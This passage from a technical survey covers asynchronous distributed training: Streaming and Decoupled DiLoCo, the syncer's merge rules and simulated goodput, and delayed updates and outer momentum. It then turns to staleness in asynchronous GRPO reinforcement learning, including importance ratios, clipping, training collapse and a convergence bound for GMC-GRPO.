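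### Streaming DiLoCo

Sending a whole model at once also causes a burst of traffic. Streaming DiLoCo spreads out the traffic by dividing the weights into fragments and merging them at different times. The workers continue training while a fragment is in transit and insert the merged version a few steps later. In the Streaming DiLoCo experiments, this short delay hardly affected quality.

Another variant, Eager DiLoCo, overlaps communication with an entire round. Each worker combines its own newest update with the other workers' updates from the previous round. *LACCO* (2026) proposes a different way to overlap the outer step with the next round of local training, without using stale updates. All these methods hide communication time, but Streaming DiLoCo still requires the workers to stay synchronized, so one broken machine can stop them all.

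### Decoupled DiLoCo

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, removes this requirement. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains its own copy and never waits for the others. A separate program, the syncer, runs on ordinary processors and merges the fragments. In the experiments, the model has 24 fragments and the syncer merges one at every step, so each fragment is merged every 24 steps. The merged fragment is due back two steps after the learners send it.

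Three rules determine what goes into a merge. The first is a quorum, the minimum number of learners that must report before the syncer goes ahead. The team usually sets it to one, so that no failure can block training.

The second rule is a grace window, which lets the syncer wait a little longer for other learners if there is time to spare. The spare time is

2 × (time per step) − (time to reach the quorum + time to merge and send).

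If a step takes one second, the first report arrives after 0.3 seconds, and merging takes 0.5 seconds, then 1.2 seconds are left. The syncer can use most of that time to collect more updates without delaying any learner.

The third rule weights each learner's contribution by

(tokens processed) × (tokens per step).

Suppose one learner has taken 24 steps of a million tokens each since the last merge. A second learner that took 12 such steps gets half the first learner's weight. A third that took 24 steps of half a million tokens each, because some of its chips had failed, gets a quarter of the first learner's weight. The third processed as much text as the second, but its smaller batches made each step noisier.

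The syncer also has to correct the length of the combined update. Decoupled DiLoCo found that the learners' outer gradients are almost perpendicular. The average of eight perpendicular vectors of equal length is 35% as long as each one, and the average of 16 is 25% as long. Decoupled DiLoCo therefore averages the lengths and directions separately for most of the model. With 16 learners, this raised a 2-billion-weight model's average score from 28.2 to 33.6 on vision tests and from 52.7 to 54.5 on text tests.

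### Simulated failures, real training

The team measured resilience by goodput, the share of the cluster's time spent on useful training steps. They assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so in a cluster of 1.2 million chips, one fails about every 26 seconds. In synchronous training, every machine must stop when a chip fails, even in an elastic system, which can reorganise itself and continue with fewer chips. With eight learners, only the one containing the broken chip has to stop.

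| Simulated cluster | Goodput, elastic synchronous | Goodput, eight learners |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 chips | 88% | 98% |
| 1.2 million chips | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million chips | 40% | 80% |

These percentages come from a simulation with assumed failure rates and repair times. The team trained real models using on the order of a thousand physical chips, reducing the batch or removing a learner as the simulated schedule required. The benchmark scores are therefore measurements, while the time saved on a million chips is a prediction. *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* (Shah and Sun, 2026) overstates the evidence by describing the largest case as healthy training on a 2.4-million-chip cluster.

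A decoupled 5-billion-weight model trained on a trillion tokens under the 1.2-million-chip schedule averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on vision tests, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for elastic synchronous training. So the frequent failures did little damage to the decoupled model's quality.

The results after further training for use as an assistant are more mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, the synchronous model scored 21.4, while the decoupled models scored 18.6 without failures and 18.3 with them. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the synchronous model scored 23.8, while the decoupled models scored 35.4 without failures and 28.7 with them. The team contrasts its findings with those of Acker and colleagues (2025), who tried a version of DiLoCo on nanochat, an open-source project for training small chatbots. In their tests, DiLoCo was already worse than synchronous training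 after the first phase, and the later phases did not close the gap.

Small models and short runs seem to be the hardest cases. After training on 26 billion tokens, the team's 2-billion-weight decoupled model scored 54.4 on text, against 55.1 for its synchronous counterpart. After 1.3 trillion tokens, it scored 64.9 against 64.5. More learners also make merging harder. In the 26-billion-token run, with no failures, the same model's vision average fell from 37.6 with 8 learners to 33.6 with 16.

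The test on unequal hardware used two types of real chips. The slowest learner was already 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added another 10% of artificial variation. The model had 2 billion weights and trained on 26 billion tokens.

| When the syncer merges | Goodput | Text average | Vision average |
|---|---|---|---|
| After all eight learners report | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| As soon as one learner reports | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
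| After one report and a grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the grace window, the syncer usually had an update from only one learner at a time, much as in Liu and colleagues' first asynchronous version. Every chip was busy, but the resulting model was much worse. A short wait restored the model's quality without reducing goodput, because it fitted into spare time. The theory of training time gives a similar result for ordinary gradients, where a server that waits for the right workers can be nearly as fast as one that never waits.

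The team also ran a real test, training a 12-billion-weight model with eight learners in four regions of the United States. Each step took about as long as it did with all the learners in one data centre. Synchronous training over the same links was more than ten times slower. The team calls this comparison somewhat contrived, because an engineer planning synchronous training across regions would reserve faster connections.

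### Late updates and outer momentum

A learner that has been cut off may return an update several rounds old, and the usual Nesterov step does not adjust for its age. Shah and Sun tested training in which every round's updates arrive late. For a model with 1 billion weights and a delay of eight rounds, Nesterov with the usual settings diverged to a loss of 241, whereas assigning equal probability to every token would give a loss of 10.8.

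The proposed remedy replaces Nesterov with a form of Adam that gives older updates less weight. An update eight rounds old gets 17% of the weight of a fresh one, and updates at least 32 rounds old get none. After tuning, this reached a loss of 7.20. But Nesterov with its momentum switched off and a learning rate of 0.1 reached 7.56, so most of the improvement came from removing momentum. If all updates are equally late, Adam's rescaling also largely cancels the lower weight.

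Momentum is so harmful here because it tightens the stability limit for delayed gradients. On a one-weight quadratic, let c be the share of the distance to the minimum that a copy covers in one round. With a delay of eight rounds and no momentum, the outer loop is stable if γc is below 2 sin(π/34), or about 0.18. At γ = 0.1, the loop is stable for every c up to 1. At γ = 0.7, it is stable only for c below 0.26, and adding Nesterov momentum of 0.9 lowers that limit to about 0.02. Inner steps that make good progress therefore destabilise the outer loop.

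The experiments are weak evidence about large training runs. The 1-billion-weight model took only 1,200 inner steps per worker, with a merge every eight steps, and ended with losses not far below chance. All the workers took turns on one chip, and the delays were artificial. Shah and Sun tested delays of up to 16 rounds as an extreme case, and write that typical delays in production runs of Decoupled DiLoCo are much shorter.

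*HeLoCo* (2026) compares each block of weights in a late update with the outer momentum, which indicates the direction in which the shared model is moving. It keeps blocks that agree with that direction and shrinks or turns those that do not. The method is intended for workers that differ in both speed and data, so a late update may contain information that no other worker has.

Shah and Sun also proved a convergence bound for smooth, non-convex losses, in which the effect of delay depends on how quickly the weighting falls with age instead of on the longest delay. The bound applies to an idealised version of their method and again limits only the size of the gradient. It assumes that each outer gradient equals, on average, the true gradient at the weights where the round began. This holds, up to a constant factor, after one inner step of SGD, but not after hundreds of steps of AdamW.

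## Does the theory cover reinforcement learning on stale data?

So far, the training examples have not depended on the network's weights, but in reinforcement learning they do. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve a language model that has already learned from text. The model writes several answers to a problem, a checking program scores them, and an update makes the better answers more likely. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used method, subtracts the average score for the group from each answer's score. The result, which many versions also rescale, is called the answer's advantage.

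*DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a training system from the Chinese company Meituan, reports that writing the answers takes 50–80% of the time in each training step. At one point in training, the longest answer had 30,720 tokens and the average was 3,536, so machines that waited for the longest one would have been idle for about 88% of the writing time.

Asynchronous systems avoid the wait. The learner, which holds the newest weights, updates them as soon as enough answers are ready, while other machines keep generating answers with older weights. On 128 chips, DORA processed 2.12 times as many tokens per second as synchronous training. But the learner trains on answers generated by an older version of the model. Staleness here is the number of updates between that version and the learner's current one.

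Synchronous training can also have some staleness, because many systems split one large batch of answers into several updates. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that accuracy fell for all three algorithms tested when the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16.

### Stale answers and delayed gradients

Write π_x(y) for the probability that a model with weights x gives answer y, and r(y) for the answer's score. Training tries to maximise the expected score J(x), whose gradient is

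∇J(x) = E[r(y) ∇log π_x(y)],

where the average runs over answers y from the model with those same weights x.

Suppose a model has one weight, x, and two possible answers. It gives answer A, which scores 1, with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and otherwise gives answer B, which scores 0. The expected score is p, and its gradient is p(1 − p). If an old version gave A with probability 0.2 and the current one gives it with probability 0.5, the correct gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A delayed gradient would be 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which was correct for the old version.

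With stale answers, the learner computes ∇log π at the current weights, where it is 0.5 for answer A, but A makes up only 20% of the data. The average is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which is not the gradient of J at either set of weights. The error can even reverse the direction of the update. If B scored 0.5, the correct gradient would be +0.125 but the uncorrected average would be −0.1, so the update would favour the worse answer because the old model gave it so often. Subtracting the average score prevents the reversal in this example, but the gradient estimate is still biased.

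The theorems on asynchronous SGD do not cover reinforcement learning on stale data, because they assume that a late gradient was correct on average for the weights the worker used to compute it.

### The importance ratio

The standard correction multiplies each answer's contribution by its importance ratio,

ρ(y) = π_current(y)/π_old(y).

For answer A, the ratio is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and the average becomes 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is exactly right. The result would be the same for any older model that sometimes gives A.

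This correction increases the variance. With fresh answers, half the samples contribute 0.5 and the rest contribute nothing, so the variance is 0.0625. With stale answers, a fifth of the samples contribute 1.25 and the rest contribute nothing, so the variance is 0.25, four times as large. If the old model gave A only 1% of the time, the ratio would be 50 and the variance would be 99 times as large as with fresh answers.

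Long answers make this much worse, because an answer's ratio is the product of the ratios of its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the ratio is about 21,000. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a few such answers can dominate an update. They track the effective sample size, commonly defined as

(Σρ)²/Σρ².

If seven answers have a ratio of 0.5 and an eighth has a ratio of 10, the effective sample size is only 1.8. Their method lowers the learning rate when this number falls, and they report stable training on answers up to 128 updates old.

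### What clipping does

Standard GRPO avoids the huge products by giving each token its own ratio. This corrects for the choice of that token, but not for how likely the current model was to write the text before it. GRPO then clips the ratio, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2, and maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2)A),

where A is now the advantage. Once a token in a good answer is more than 1.2 times as likely as before, it stops contributing to the gradient. So does a token in a bad answer once it is less than 0.8 times as likely.

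Clipping limits variance but brings back bias. In the two-answer example, the good answer has a ratio of 2.5 and the bad answer has a ratio of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Both are past their limits, so the learner gets no gradient, even though the model still gives the bad answer half the time. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found that widening the range to between 0 and 5 restored fast early learning on very stale answers, so those answers still contained useful information. But the wider range also let through updates that destabilised training.

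Clipping also leaves the ratio unbounded when a token in a bad answer has become more likely, because the formula then selects the unclipped term. It doesn't keep the new model close to the old one either. *Stale but Stable* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that clipping checks only the tokens that the old model wrote, so the probabilities of all the others can change freely.

### When training collapses

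In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, on mathematics problems with GRPO. Synchronous training was stable. With a staleness of 8 updates, the score collapsed after about 220 steps and never recovered. It collapsed after about 150 steps with a staleness of 16, and after about 130 steps with a staleness of 32. Larger models also showed sharp drops or large swings at a staleness of 16. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

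| Model | Synchronous GRPO | GRPO, staleness 16 | GAC, staleness 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% | 21.4% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.9% | 32.9% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.4% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 48.0% | 53.7% |

Successive gradients are almost perpendicular in synchronous training, but with stale answers they begin to line up before the collapses. The proposed remedy, GAC, uses this alignment as a warning sign. If the alignment is moderate, GAC shrinks the part of the new gradient that lies along the previous one, and if it is strong, GAC skips the update.

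Staleness alone does not determine whether a run collapses. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, sent new weights to the answering machines every S updates and varied both S and the learning rate. Staleness therefore rose from 0 to S − 1 and then returned to zero. Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights collapsed after the same numbers of updates:

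| Learning rate | S = 8 | S = 16 | S = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | 160 | 160 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | stable | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on S times the learning rate. Runs were stable when this product was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Doubling S therefore roughly halves the largest safe learning rate, much as doubling a long delay does for gradient descent on a quadratic. The time a run took to collapse depended only on the learning rate. Halving the rate could double the time before a collapse without preventing it, so a long period of rising scores is weak evidence that a run is stable.

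Song and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which biased updates move the model away from the version that generated the answers, which increases the bias. If the drift keeps its direction and AdamW keeps its speed roughly constant, the model leaves the region where the stale answers are useful once the learning rates, summed over updates, reach a fixed total. They prove this only for a simplified mathematical model that assumes the drift persists.

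The numbers in the table are also neat partly because of how collapse was measured. Song and colleagues dated a collapse to the first set of transmitted weights that scored badly, so with S = 32 they could not detect one before update 32. Most settings had a single run. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, greater staleness did make collapse happen earlier, which is consistent with the feedback model if the drift has not yet reached full speed. Qwen3-8B, tested only at S = 16, followed the same inverse relation but lasted twice as long at each learning rate that led to collapse. The limits therefore have to be measured again for each model and set-up.

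Yang and colleagues saw a model with 30 billion weights fail late in training when they sent out new weights only every eight steps. Its benchmark score first rose to about 0.34, then fell to about 0.14 by step 449. When they sent out new weights after every step, the score stayed near 0.30.

### Why DORA's runs did not collapse

DORA allows answers to be up to three versions old, yet Hu and colleagues report no loss of quality. Over 100 training steps of a model with 32 billion weights, the average score stayed close to that of synchronous training, although it rose somewhat more slowly when answers could be up to three versions old than when they could be at most one version old.

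This may be consistent with the collapses at a staleness of 16. DORA counts versions, and each version in these experiments covers 16 updates, so three versions could mean about 48 updates. But three is the maximum, and answers were on average only about one version old. Each update also used 512 answers, which reduces noise. Since the safe staleness depends on the learning rate and the model, one stable run at a given bound is weak evidence that another set-up would be stable at the same bound.

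Hu and colleagues also found that fresh answers were correct 58.9% of the time, compared with 55.6% for answers one version old. They attribute the gap to harder problems, which lead to longer answers that are more likely to finish after the weights have changed. When they grouped problems by difficulty, the gap within each group was at most 0.6 percentage points.

But they defined difficulty by the pass rate, which was also the quantity they were comparing. If staleness cut the correct answers to a problem from 10 out of 16 to 6 out of 16, the problem would move to a harder group, and the comparison within groups would largely miss the drop. The main comparison also covers only answers zero or one version old. More fundamentally, a pass rate measures how good the stale answers are, not what the learner gains from them, so the reward curves are the relevant evidence about learning. The old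 model in the two-answer example could give excellent answers on other problems and still produce a biased gradient.

The drawback of discarding the oldest answers is that they are often the longest and come from harder problems. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) separates the staleness that builds up while the model generates an answer from the staleness that builds up while the answer waits in a queue. Its method discards answers only when the queue is too full, and it penalises a long generation time less if the model's probabilities for the text have barely changed. On mathematics problems, the method matched synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time.

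### A convergence theorem for GMC-GRPO

*Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) proves a convergence bound that shows explicitly how delay affects convergence. Xu and colleagues had already proved a bound for asynchronous GRPO, but it includes the bias from staleness as an unknown quantity, so it guarantees nothing if that bias grows. *Asynchronous Policy Gradient Aggregation for Efficient Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds the time a version of Rennala needs to find a point with a small gradient, but it does not bound the effect of stale answers on GRPO.

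GMC-GRPO (group mass capping), a method from He and colleagues, uses the ratio of the whole answer. If the average ratio in a group exceeds a cap c, the method scales down all the ratios in the group so that their average equals c. For example, if four answers have ratios of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 4.5, their average is 1.5. With a cap of 1.28, the method multiplies all four ratios by about 0.85. An earlier method, TIC-GRPO, would discard the fourth answer and leave the others unchanged.

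The theorem makes three main assumptions:

1. The gradient of each token's log-probability changes smoothly with the weights.
2. No token's probability falls below some positive minimum. The bound depends only on the logarithm of this minimum.
3. Before capping, the ratios make the gradient correct on average at the current weights. This excludes systems that discard late answers.

Under the third assumption, delay does no harm until the cap takes effect. In τ updates, the weights move a distance of order ητ. The divergence between the old and new models' answers is at most of order η²τ², and so is the bias from capping. Squaring the bias gives η⁴τ⁴. After N updates, the average squared gradient of J is therefore at most of order

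1/(ηN) + cη + c³η⁴M₄/log²(2c − 1),

where M₄ is the average fourth power of the delay. The first two terms are those of ordinary SGD, apart from constants that grow with the maximum answer length.

With η proportional to 1/√N and a suitable cap, delay does not change the rate as long as M₄ grows no faster than N^(3/2). For a constant delay, τ can grow like N^(3/8), which is about 180 for a million updates, ignoring constants, compared with 1,000 for delayed gradients. Because delays enter the bound to the fourth power, a few very late answers can loosen it considerably. If 99% of answers have a delay of 1 and the rest a delay of 100, the average delay is 2, but the bound is the same as for a constant delay of 32.

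At a cap of 1.28, the delay term is about 250 times larger for TIC-GRPO, but the measured difference is much smaller. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B for 800 updates with fixed delays and measured the share of correct answers on the MATH500 benchmark, which was 25.6% before training.

| Delay in updates | GRPO | TIC-GRPO | GMC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.3% | 63.6% | 62.9% |
| 32 | 45.2% | 61.7% | 60.8% |
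| 64 | 40.9% | 60.3% | 60.4% |
| 128 | 35.3% | 55.4% | 59.0% |
| 256 | 32.1% | 46.2% | 48.3% |
| 512 | 30.2% | 38.2% | 42.0% |

TIC-GRPO already gave most of the improvement over GRPO. With a delay of 512, the first 512 of the 800 updates used answers from the untrained model, so slow progress is unsurprising.

In a second experiment, longer answers arrived later, as they do in practice, with average delays of about 140 to 160. He and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not formally cover this case. On Qwen3-8B, GMC-GRPO got 59.6% of sampled answers correct, compared with 36.1% for plain GRPO and 35.6% for GAC, which had nearly matched synchronous training at a staleness of 16. Another method, A-3PO, beat GMC-GRPO on the smallest model but collapsed on Qwen3-8B after about 430 updates. All these runs used AdamW, whereas the theorem covers plain gradient steps.

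The theorem guarantees a small average gradient, which doesn't imply a high score. In the two-answer example, the gradient is p(1 − p), which is close to zero whether the model nearly always gives the right answer or nearly always gives the wrong one. At p = 0.001, the model is wrong 99.9% of the time, but the squared gradient is only about one millionth.
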